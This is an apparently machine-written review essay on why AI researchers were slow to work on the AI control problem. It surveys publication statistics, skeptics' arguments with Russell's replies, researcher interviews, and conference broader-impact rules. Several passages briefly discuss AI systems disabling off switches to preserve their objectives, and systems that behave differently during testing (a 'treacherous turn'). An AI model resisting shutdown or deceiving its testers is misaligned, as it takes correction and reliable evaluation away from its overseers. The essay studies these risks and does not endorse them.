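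Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are right about the literature they searched, but their method partly determined the result. Statisticians use "robust" for any method that copes with bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers about noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it also left out most preprints and everything on the online forums where people who worry about general AI publish much of their work. Some researchers may also describe long-term research in terms of smaller problems, as Critch and Krueger suggested. The review gives a good picture of what journals and conferences had accepted by late 2023, but it probably understates how much research on the control problem existed.

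### Growth in number and growth in share

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers had grown faster and faster since 2016, the year after the grants and the year *Concrete Problems* came out. They attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning, which was also rapidly increasing the number of AI papers of every kind.

A rise in the number of safety papers doesn't by itself show that the field changed its priorities. For example, a hypothetical field publishes 10,000 papers in one year, 100 of them on safety, and 50,000 five years later, 500 of them on safety. Its safety research has grown fivefold but is still 1% of the total. That growth is progress if solving the control problem takes a fixed amount of work, but not if safety researchers have to keep up with everybody else's new systems.

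Applying the same definition to every year, which is necessary to measure the change in share, is hard. Roytburg and Miller took their terms mainly from recent surveys of the two fields. Someone who wrote about a harmful planner in 1994 had no reason to use the phrase "scalable oversight", so searching older papers for current terms would make early safety research look scarcer than it was. Their data for 2025 also leave out two of the largest machine-learning conferences, whose proceedings weren't yet available, so comparing that year's total with the previous one might show a decline that didn't happen.

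### How many people do safety research

The same data give a rough idea of how many people work on safety. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had published on safety but not on ethics. Only 1,233 had written more than one of the papers in the collection. Most of the others were probably students, or specialists in something else who helped with a single project. Another 2,328 authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects, so between about 1,200 and 3,600 people repeatedly published on safety at these conferences.

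Even the lower figure covers six years and includes people whose two papers were both about chatbots. But the count misses staff at AI companies who publish only in technical reports, or not at all.

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%, so the separation between specialists is real. But this separation applies to fewer people than it seems to. The published percentages for the two camps produce exactly 83.1% only if the calculation omits authors who work on both subjects or assigns each of them to one side. Those authors make up 51% of everyone with at least two papers.

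Roytburg and Miller also warned that the connections between the camps depend on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking one camp to the other. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of that dependence comes from the few researchers who write papers with many colleagues, and would exist even if the two camps got along.

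## Reasons researchers gave for not engaging, and the replies

Most AI researchers who never worked on the control problem didn't explain why. A few well-known ones did, mostly between 2014 and 2023, when journalists kept asking them about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Stuart Russell collected many of their arguments and answered them, so part of the debate is easiest to find in his replies to short quotations from them. This favors Russell, since a remark from an interview is easier to refute than a carefully argued paper. Some of the arguments he lists are weak, such as the claim that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, but others deserve a better hearing than he gave them.

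### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In early 2015, he said in the Splinter interview *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either might be a pressing issue in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now. He repeated the comparison in a written answer on Quora, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, adding that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet.

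Ng claimed both that general AI is very far off and that nobody can do useful work on its dangers yet.

Ng cited machine translation as evidence that human-level AI was far off. The best systems had learned from nearly every text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Machines now translate between the two languages well enough for much everyday work. Ng was right that people learn from much less text, and they still do, but this turned out to be poor evidence that machines would stay behind for centuries.

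The best-known reply came from Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article of October 2019. He argued that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long it will take to prepare as well as on when it will arrive:

latest safe starting date = arrival date − years needed to prepare.

The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argued that research should begin at once because it would take several decades, even though the article predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. A later version of the argument used an asteroid as a comparison: if astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work.

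Ng could accept the formula and still wait. If general AI arrives in 2315 and preparing takes 50 years, work can start in 2265. Russell's reply succeeds only if there is a real chance that Ng is wrong about the date. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of general AI by 2045 and preparing takes 40 years. Anyone who starts after 2005 then has a 10% chance of finishing too late, even if the most likely arrival date is centuries away.

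The asteroid comparison also depends on people knowing how to prepare. Astronomers can calculate an orbit, and engineers know how to build a rocket. Ng's second claim, that AI researchers had nothing comparable to do, could be true even if general AI were close, but it was hard to defend in 2015. Soares and colleagues had presented their analysis of the shutdown button only weeks before his interview, and Weld and Etzioni had built their harm-avoiding planner in 1994. Ng had also served on the 2009 AAAI panel, which recommended research on verifying what complex systems might do. He could fairly have objected that nobody knew whether such work would apply to the machines that eventually arrived. The asteroid comparison doesn't address that objection, which is much better than the one he made.

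Russell also thought Ng had picked the wrong comparison. Companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI, whereas nobody is seriously trying to move billions of people to Mars. He suggested comparing AI development instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Ng was partly answering a different question, since his interviewer had asked whether he foresaw "sentient AI". He said that the people he talked to didn't think they were on a path to sentience, and that he saw no way for the software he wrote to "turn evil". The bottle factory scenario requires neither sentience nor malice. In 2016 Allan Dafoe and Russell wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the risk comes from deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives,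 with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible.

### Doubts about general AI and about losing control

Some researchers doubted that anyone would ever build the machines. The 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study said that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell believed this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. The sentence is ambiguous, because it begins by mentioning the movies and may be more about a race of robots than about intelligence. But some researchers did hold that view, since a quarter of the Fellows in Oren Etzioni's poll that year answered "never".

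Russell asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of matter outperforms the human brain. A skeptic can accept that a better arrangement is possible and still doubt that people are clever enough to find it.

The writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people do. By Kelly's reasoning, people would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet the chimpanzees' survival still depends on what people decide. Kelly's point is a problem for anyone who, like Chalmers, wants to put "10% more intelligent" in an equation. But people could lose control to a machine that was better than them only at the things that give them control.

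Other researchers accepted that the machines might be built but didn't see why they would be hard to control. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one into them. McCarthy had told Michie much the same in 1972. Russell answered with Omohundro's argument that a machine can't achieve its objective if somebody has switched it off. He compared hoping to switch off a superintelligent machine to hoping to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, just by putting stones on the right squares.

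But Russell claimed too much when he wrote that self-preservation would follow from "any objective". In the off-switch game, from his own group at Berkeley, a robot that is unsure enough of what its user wants does not disable its off switch. His claim applies to machines that pursue a fixed objective without that uncertainty, and his article says that researchers should stop building them.

In a public argument with Russell on Facebook that autumn, LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without adding safeguards. He may be right, but somebody has to work out what the safeguards are, and Soares and colleagues had tried in 2015 without finding a complete answer.

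The roboticist Rodney Brooks was doubtful for a different reason. He thought a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would also understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell replied that it might understand this and carry on anyway, because its goals didn't include avoiding the problems. He wrote that a self-driving car, similarly, won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

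Later evidence supports Brooks's argument more than Russell's reply suggests. Systems that learn from human writing usually work out what a vague request means, and they often act on that meaning even when it differs from the literal wording. Such a system running a bottle factory might well ask about the unsold stock. But this evidence comes from everyday requests, and a system can understand what its makers want without being reliably motivated by it.

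Etzioni compared fear of AI to the fear that made weavers throw their shoes into the first mechanical looms. In *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), he traced the alarming headlines largely to Nick Bostrom. Russell replied by listing people with obvious technical knowledge who had raised the same concern, including Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky. The list rebuts the charge that people who worry about AI don't understand it, but their expertise doesn't make the argument sound.

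More usefully, Etzioni later said what would worry him. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarizes his list of warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. They include machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success on limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. He thought it would be too late by the time a machine passed the full test. Language models have since done very well on the limited language tests he had in mind, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. It is arguable whether the taxis count as "fully" self-driving, and this is a weakness of the list, because people can keep disputing whether each sign has appeared until all of them have.

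### Dietterich and Horvitz's middle position

In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz doubted that the intelligence explosion Good described was possible, but they still listed five kinds of risk that needed attention: programming errors, cyberattacks, systems that take instructions too literally, confusion when people and machines hand control back and forth, and damage to the economy. To illustrate the third, they imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, which would endanger everyone on the road if the car obeyed literally.

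This is Wiener's problem of badly stated goals, applied to driving, and a researcher can work on it while thinking that Good was completely wrong about an intelligence explosion. Their position makes Good's argument much less relevant to when research should start. Skeptics could also have taken this position decades earlier, since Samuel could have studied badly stated goals in 1960 without conceding that machines have a will.

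The weakness of this argument is that it assumes small failures resemble large ones. If a car drives too fast, the mistake is obvious on its first trip, but Bostrom's treacherous turn would come without such a warning.

### Fear of another winter

AI researchers have good reason to fear hype. LeCun told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that the field had gone through several winters because people claimed things they couldn't deliver. Warnings that AI may soon end civilization can do the same damage as a sales pitch, because they also imply that AI will soon be extremely powerful. Investors and governments may feel cheated if it isn't, and they may restrict the research if they believe the warnings. Mark Zuckerberg said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis.

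Russell thought this objection was backwards, and asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He argued that nobody gets the benefits of a technology if its risks destroy it, and gave nuclear power as an example. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

Public fear helped to shrink the nuclear industry. A critic could instead use this example to argue that AI researchers are right to avoid alarming the public, but that argument is weaker because the fear followed real accidents.

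AI's own history doesn't support the objection either. Warnings about losing control of AI had no obvious part in the cuts after the Lighthill report or in the collapse of the late 1980s. After 2014 the warnings became much louder while investment grew enormously. That growth had other causes, so it doesn't prove that the warnings are harmless, but it is hard to find a case in which AI researchers lost funding because of them.

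Russell suspected that the real motive was "tribalism", a habit of uniting against anything that looks like an attack on AI. He found it odd to defend AI by insisting that it will never succeed. Samuel's irritation with Wiener fits this description, but Russell's explanation is a guess about why people held a view, which doesn't show that the view was wrong.

### Harms that are already here

Many researchers who declined to work on long-term consequences thought something else mattered more. Ng told an interviewer in 2015 that the bigger worry was smart machines displacing workers faster than industrialization had displaced farm labourers. Two years later, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he said hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash the problem of lost jobs.

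Researchers in AI ethics made this charge more forcefully. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose what data they trained their systems on.

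*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes the different histories of machine learning fairness and AI safety. Fairness research grew after journalists and lawyers showed that particular systems were treating people unequally, for example in decisions about who should stay in jail before trial. It had victims and data from the start. AI safety began with a future danger, human extinction, and people in the field spent a lot of time forecasting. Each group could easily think the other had missed the point.

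The ethics critics are relevant to the control problem because some of their objections concern method as well as timing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, a tradition engineers developed for systems such as aircraft and software that controls machinery. That tradition treats safety as a property of the machine, operators, managers and rules together, so nobody can make a model safe in isolation. On this view, even a perfect solution to the shutdown problem would fail in a company whose managers had reasons never to press the button.

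The simplest reply to the charge of distraction is that caring about one harm doesn't have to mean caring less about another. At least one experiment on the public has found that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms. Critics can answer that money and careers are still limited, since a student who spends four years on corrigibility can't use that time to study discrimination in lending.

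Seth Baum was one of several people who tried to end the dispute. In 2018 he called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that their disagreement mattered less than the division between researchers who build AI because it is intellectually interesting and those who build it to benefit society. He placed both sides in the second group and thought both would gain if more of their colleagues joined it. He added that it would often make sense to emphasize near-term AI, because more people care about it.

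Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that the division into two camps was a mistake, because the connections between near and distant problems deserved more attention. A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone tried to clarify the vocabulary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini proposed counting any project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They proposed this because a field's boundaries affect who reads whose work, who gets money, and which experts politicians invite to speak.

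Baum's proposal is the most relevant to the delay. If he is right, the main obstacle was a custom of treating the social effects of AI as someone else's job, which held back work on privacy in 1975 as well as work on the control problem. The reception Weizenbaum got in 1976 supports this view. But Baum's proposed truce works better for some kinds of research than others. A method for explaining a system's decisions may help both a rejected loan applicant and the operator of a superhuman planner, but an audit for racial bias does little for the off-switch problem. A shared list of problems also does not help someone who thinks the wrong people have the money.

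*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) cites a recent classification by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh of how the two communities deal with each other. The four categories are open confrontation, disengagement, peaceful coexistence in separate compartments, and critical attempts to build bridges, which still seem rare enough to need advocates.

### Hinton, Bengio and Ng in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought so. He had also come to believe that digital systems might learn in a better way than brains do. His reason was that thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it almost immediately, while people have to put what they know into words, which is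 slower.

Yoshua Bengio had read Russell's book on the control problem but expected the danger to be far off. He changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. He later thought that wanting to feel good about his own work had made it easier to ignore the danger.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because their forecast of the date changed, as Selman had found with the panelists of 2009. Neither needed a new argument about control. Their old position was reasonable if it rested on that forecast, and their change of mind shows that it did, at least partly. But the position was also fragile, since within a few months both men had to revise a forecast of decades.

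Ng saw the same systems but still considered the threat of extinction vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (October 2023). One of his former students, Sam Altman of OpenAI, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction that May. The new evidence didn't compel agreement, so other differences between these researchers, in temperament or in what they thought safety research could achieve, must have mattered too.

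### What researchers told an interviewer

Famous people's opinions are a poor guide to what ordinary researchers think. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT. Of the 97, 92 had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences the previous year. The sample had a median age of about 30 and was 90% male. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers the first 11 interviews published, Gates found participants by emailing strangers, paid them, and talked to them for 40 to 60 minutes.

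Gates asked researchers when general AI would arrive, then presented two arguments. The first, the alignment argument, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was Omohundro's argument about the off switch.

Three quarters of the group said at some point that people would eventually build general AI. Of those, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years, 40% thought 50 to 200 years, and 18% thought longer, though some gave more than one answer. Most of the group could therefore have made Ng's argument that general AI is far off.

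Their commonest objections to the alignment argument were different from his:

- Researchers would solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI.
- Human beings have alignment problems too.
- People would test the systems and fix them before using them.
- Designers wouldn't choose an objective that caused the problem.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

The first and third objections reasonably describe how engineering usually works. Bridges and aircraft became safer because engineers studied failures. The reply is that this method works only if people survive the failures and notice them, and a system that behaves differently during tests would defeat it. The comparison with people is also limited, because no single person can copy himself or outthink everybody else. The same reply applies to the fourth objection, which is LeCun's.

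The interviews also show how unsettled these opinions were. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both within an hour. Of the 30 who said that general AI would never happen, nine later gave a date for it. Many interviewees were apparently working out their views as they spoke, so it would be wrong to treat those views as the reasons for decisions they had made years before.

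Gates asked 55 researchers whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of those said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The others tended to say that it wasn't their problem, that they weren't close enough to the most advanced systems, or that they would want to see examples of the danger in existing systems first. Many researchers also assumed that companies, governments or somebody else were already dealing with it.

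Five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Both figures probably overstate how well the method worked. Gates acknowledged that very few people answered the emails, which made the sample unusually friendly. Gates also didn't ask everyone every question, partly to avoid annoying skeptics, and one person categorized most of the answers with little checking. But the request for a specific question is believable, because someone who only wanted to please an interviewer would be unlikely to make it.

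### Two studies of people who do safety research

Researchers who declined to join explain only part of the delay, since the people already worried about general AI decided how to recruit others. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Large-scale funding from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped the community grow in 2022, until his company went bankrupt that November.

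This community did much of the early work that university departments wouldn't do. But a computer scientist who wanted to follow it had to read web forums, and might reasonably wonder whether accepting the technical problem meant accepting the moral philosophy too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point more sympathetically, saying that these researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Even if the community is inward-looking, its conclusions may be right, and Ahmed and colleagues don't show that they are false.

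In August 2026 Bo and colleagues reported a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviews with 17. They asked why the field does so little research on human subjects, such as watching how people use a system. This is a different question from why so few people worked on long-term consequences, but the study is one of the few to ask researchers what stops them from doing work they consider valuable.

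On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), surveyed researchers rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3. Effects on their careers and publications scored only about 1, but the interviews suggest that career incentives do matter. One researcher had a colleague who wanted to give up studying people and go back to computer benchmarks, because benchmarks give good results in a few months. That colleague would presumably have answered "lack of time" on the survey, though researchers are short of time mainly because somebody expects their next paper soon. Another interviewee, whose supervisor only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI, planned to slip the work that mattered into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

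Interviewees mentioned money more explicitly. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Early theoretical work on the control problem was cheap by comparison, so lack of money can't have stopped most people from doing it.

### Six explanations for the delay

Historians, philosophers and AI researchers have suggested at least six reasons why the technical response took so long, and several could be true at once. For each reason, the table gives one observation that would support it and one that would count against it.

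| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| There was no tractable problem | Papers multiply soon after someone states a concrete problem, while opinions about the danger stay the same | A concrete problem goes unused for years |
| Careers and publication rewarded other work | Researchers with secure jobs take up the subject before others do | Secure researchers avoid it just as much |
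| Researchers were defending their funding | They talk less about dangers when budgets are under threat | They are just as quiet when money is plentiful |
| They distrusted outsiders | The same argument gets a better hearing from a respected AI researcher | Colleagues ignore respected researchers too |
| They expected AI to solve its own problems | People who wait give this as their reason | People who expect no such help wait just as long |
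| They had good grounds for disagreeing | Skeptics say in advance what would change their minds, and it does | Skeptics keep their conclusion after their evidence has gone out of date |

The evidence for the first explanation, a shortage of problems to work on, is mixed. Safety papers multiplied after *Concrete Problems* in 2016, although researchers' estimates of the danger had hardly changed, and Gates's interviewees asked for this kind of help. But few researchers built on Weld and Etzioni's planner after 1994. The shortage probably explains much of the delay before about 1990 and less of it afterward.

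Career incentives explain the reluctance of young researchers in the 2010s better than that of the men at Lake Como, who had secure positions and still turned down Michie's invitations. Andrus and colleagues noted that AI safety still had no independent conference in 2021, which must have made it a risky choice for a student who needed publications. The desire to protect funding is a weaker explanation. The Lighthill episode is the best evidence for it, but the expert-systems boom of the 1980s brought plenty of money and almost no work on the control problem.

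Some researchers did distrust outsiders. Selman said that the 2009 panelists found the outside warnings alarmist. But this distrust can't explain why the field also neglected Michie, Weld and Etzioni, who were insiders. In 1972 McCarthy expected AI to solve its own problems, and by 1982 Good was considering the same idea. Samuel did not expect this, but he also saw no need for research on long-term consequences.

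The case that disagreement was justified is strongest for researchers like Hinton, who had a reason for disagreeing and acknowledged when it no longer held. It is weaker for those who said advanced AI was "too far off" and then switched to another objection when it seemed closer. The two groups are hard to tell apart in surveys, because both would have answered in 2016 that other problems were more valuable.

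All six explanations rely heavily on what researchers said, and people often don't know why they neglected something. Bengio needed a shock to notice that he had been avoiding the issue. A researcher in 1985 who said it was too early to study long-term consequences might have believed it or might have feared ridicule from his head of department, and either way he would have gone back to work on his expert system. It is usually more informative to change a suspected cause, by offering a grant or requiring a statement about consequences, and see whether researchers act differently.

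## Experiments and rule changes that put consequences before researchers

In 2020 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required all authors to write about the consequences of the research they submitted. This was close to the experiment that someone studying the field's slow response would want to run, but it had no comparison group of authors exempt from the requirement.

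### The 2020 rule

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) explains that authors had to write a statement covering the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, both good and bad. The statement didn't count toward the page limit. Official guidance was thin and partly contradictory. According to one page, reviewers couldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, but according to another, they might reject it on ethical grounds. In a theoretical paper, authors could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

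About 9% of submitted papers had no statement, though every accepted paper had to include one in its final version. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that 185 authors or teams (10%) had effectively opted out. The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable". The researchers counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and judged the 361 shorter statements by hand, so the other 90% wrote something but did not necessarily give it much thought.

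The rule almost certainly caused researchers to write the statements. An earlier study had found that explicit discussion of benefits or harms to society was extremely rare in influential machine-learning papers. Even in the conference's theory category, where the opt-out rate was highest, three quarters of the papers had a statement that counted as an attempt.

Authors had little reason to write their broader impact statements well. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 submissions that year. It sent only 13 to its ethics advisers, according to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers, the vast majority had spent less than two hours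 on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

### What the authors wrote

The average statement was 169 words long. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. That statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, all near-term consequences, although Dario Amodei, one of the paper's authors, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* four years earlier.

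To find out which consequences people named, Nanayakkara and colleagues read the papers' statements in random order and stopped after 300, when new ones added little. They didn't start with a list of categories. Instead, one of them grouped similar passages into themes and the other two checked the groupings. They then counted the statements under each theme, and a statement could count under several.

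| Consequence discussed | Statements | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 | 21% |
| Privacy | 58 | 19% |
| Usefulness for a wider range of tasks | 46 | 15% |
| Accuracy | 38 | 13% |
| Ease of interpreting a system | 31 | 10% |
| Environment | 30 | 10% |
| Jobs | 19 | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 18 | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 17 | 6% |

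The most common consequence stated was therefore that a method would run faster or with fewer resources, which is often just the paper's technical result. Loss of control isn't among the themes, though a few authors may have mentioned it, since scattered remarks wouldn't necessarily have formed a theme.

Only 31 of the 300 statements covered when effects would occur, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones. In 193 statements, researchers named who might be affected, ranging from a whole field such as health care to a specific group such as people with aphasia. Descriptions of harm varied just as much in detail. One team explained that genetic risk scores work better for people of European ancestry and could therefore widen gaps in health. Another wrote that a failure of its method for cleaning up images could lead to "biases or failures" elsewhere, without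 specifying the kind of bias.

Some authors mentioned no harms. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a method helping hospitals, without using either kind of word.

These researchers may still have seen a long-term danger, since many AI researchers acknowledged one in surveys. The rule asked authors about their own paper, and one paper rarely brings general AI noticeably closer. One team argued that its method only improved on existing capabilities, so it was unlikely to help anyone misuse them. The same may be true of nearly every paper at a conference, even though the papers together move the field a long way. Asking about papers one at a time is therefore a poor way to get researchers to think about the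 consequences of the whole field's success.

The statements also can't show what researchers in 1975 would have written if a conference had required similar statements. By 2020, authors could draw on a large literature on bias and privacy, two of the topics they raised most often. Authors in 1975 would have had to work out much more for themselves.

### From a statement to a checklist

The requirement lasted one year. The next conference's organizers, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The organizers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that also covered topics such as reproducibility. One question was whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. They could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and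 "no" was acceptable. Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, which the organizers raised from eight pages to nine, though authors could use the extra page for something else.

The change also made the rule's effects harder to study. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out at the time that without a separate section, a researcher who wanted to repeat the 2020 counts would have to search every paper in full.

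The NeurIPS checklist is still compulsory in 2026. The current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) tells authors that they don't need a section on broader impacts but should still consider possible harms. The checklist guidelines add that the conference will reject a paper without a checklist, but that answering "no" or "n/a" is generally not a reason for rejection. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, shows how little an author has to write. Its checklist answers "No" to the question of whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. The explanation is that the paper briefly mentions one benefit, making it harder for scientists to rework an analysis until it gives the result they want, and doesn't address any harms. The answer is honest, and the method may well be harmless.

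The guidelines also exempt much of the research that matters most for general AI from discussing its consequences. Researchers who improve an image generator should mention that people could use it to make fake images, but those who invent a better general method for training neural networks don't have to mention that it would help people build such generators faster. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid pages of speculation, but it also lets researchers leave out the long-term consequences of general-purpose methods.

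*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of research on AI and music, criticizes the NeurIPS checklist for not reaching a paper's readers and for making ethics look like bureaucracy. NeurIPS now publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper, so the first criticism is out of date. EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, adopted the same policy in 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). The criticism about bureaucracy is harder to rebut, because an author can complete the question on impacts in a few seconds.

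NeurIPS regularly runs randomized experiments on its reviewing process and plans more for 2026. But in 2020 it required a broader impact statement in every submitted paper, so the published statements can't show whether writing about consequences changes anyone's research. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought most authors had written their statements near the end of a project, when it was too late to change much.

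### Whether ethics reviewers change the research

A newer study from another conference, ICLR, comes closer to measuring what researchers do. Its reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and ICLR publishes the reviews even of papers it rejects. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with a flag. ICLR had rejected 1,857 of these or the authors had withdrawn them, and the team managed to match 446 with a later public version. They then compared the two versions to see what the authors had done about the concern:

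- In 217 cases (49%), they had made no visible change.
- In 153 cases (34%), they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding to the discussion of limitations.
- In 76 cases (17%), they had changed the methods or procedures, for example by removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent or adding a safety evaluation.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often conceded a point while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left the concession out of the next version. One author described peer review as "really about an editorial process". Only three of the 25 researchers they invited agreed to an interview, so the interviews are weak evidence of what most authors think.

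The 17% doesn't measure how much the flags achieved, because some of those authors might have made the same changes anyway, and the study has no comparison group of similar papers without flags. It also can't include people who dropped a project entirely because of a flag. The study does show that authors usually left the flagged methods and procedures unchanged, even when they rewrote the text around them. By the time a reviewer objects, the authors have already chosen the problem and run most of the experiments. Good and Michie wanted researchers to discuss consequences long before they had built the machine, so a flag on a finished paper is a poor test of their proposal. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review early in each project, which would test it better.

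### Which readings researchers liked

Vael Gates, who had interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, also ran a small study with Collin Burns on how researchers react to texts and talks about AI risk. They contacted randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences for the study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* About 28 people rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

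The researchers most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an article by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and Stuart Russell. They tended not to like an article by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and they liked a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith even less. Overall, they preferred technical writing to philosophical writing, and texts by machine-learning researchers to texts by others. Many objected to speculation and to the emphasis on extinction, and asked for empirical evidence.

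But the texts differed in content as well as style. Readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's series has little about AI risk until the last of its four posts, so researchers may have liked it because it gave them less to disagree with. Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether a text had changed anyone's mind, so their results show only which texts researchers liked.

The study also can't separate two of the explanations for the delay, a lack of concrete problems and distrust of outsiders, because respected insiders had written most of the technical texts. One reader suggested showing people the same article under different authors' names. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but didn't expect to have the money or access to researchers to run such a test.

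Gates and Burns recommended short technical introductions and lists of problems that researchers could start on immediately. This advice is sensible, but it may not have been enough for earlier generations of researchers, since few followed up on Weld and Etzioni's planner.

### Extinction and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with members of the public to test the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial, then asked how worried they were about different risks. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying that the experiments had 10,800 participants in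 total.

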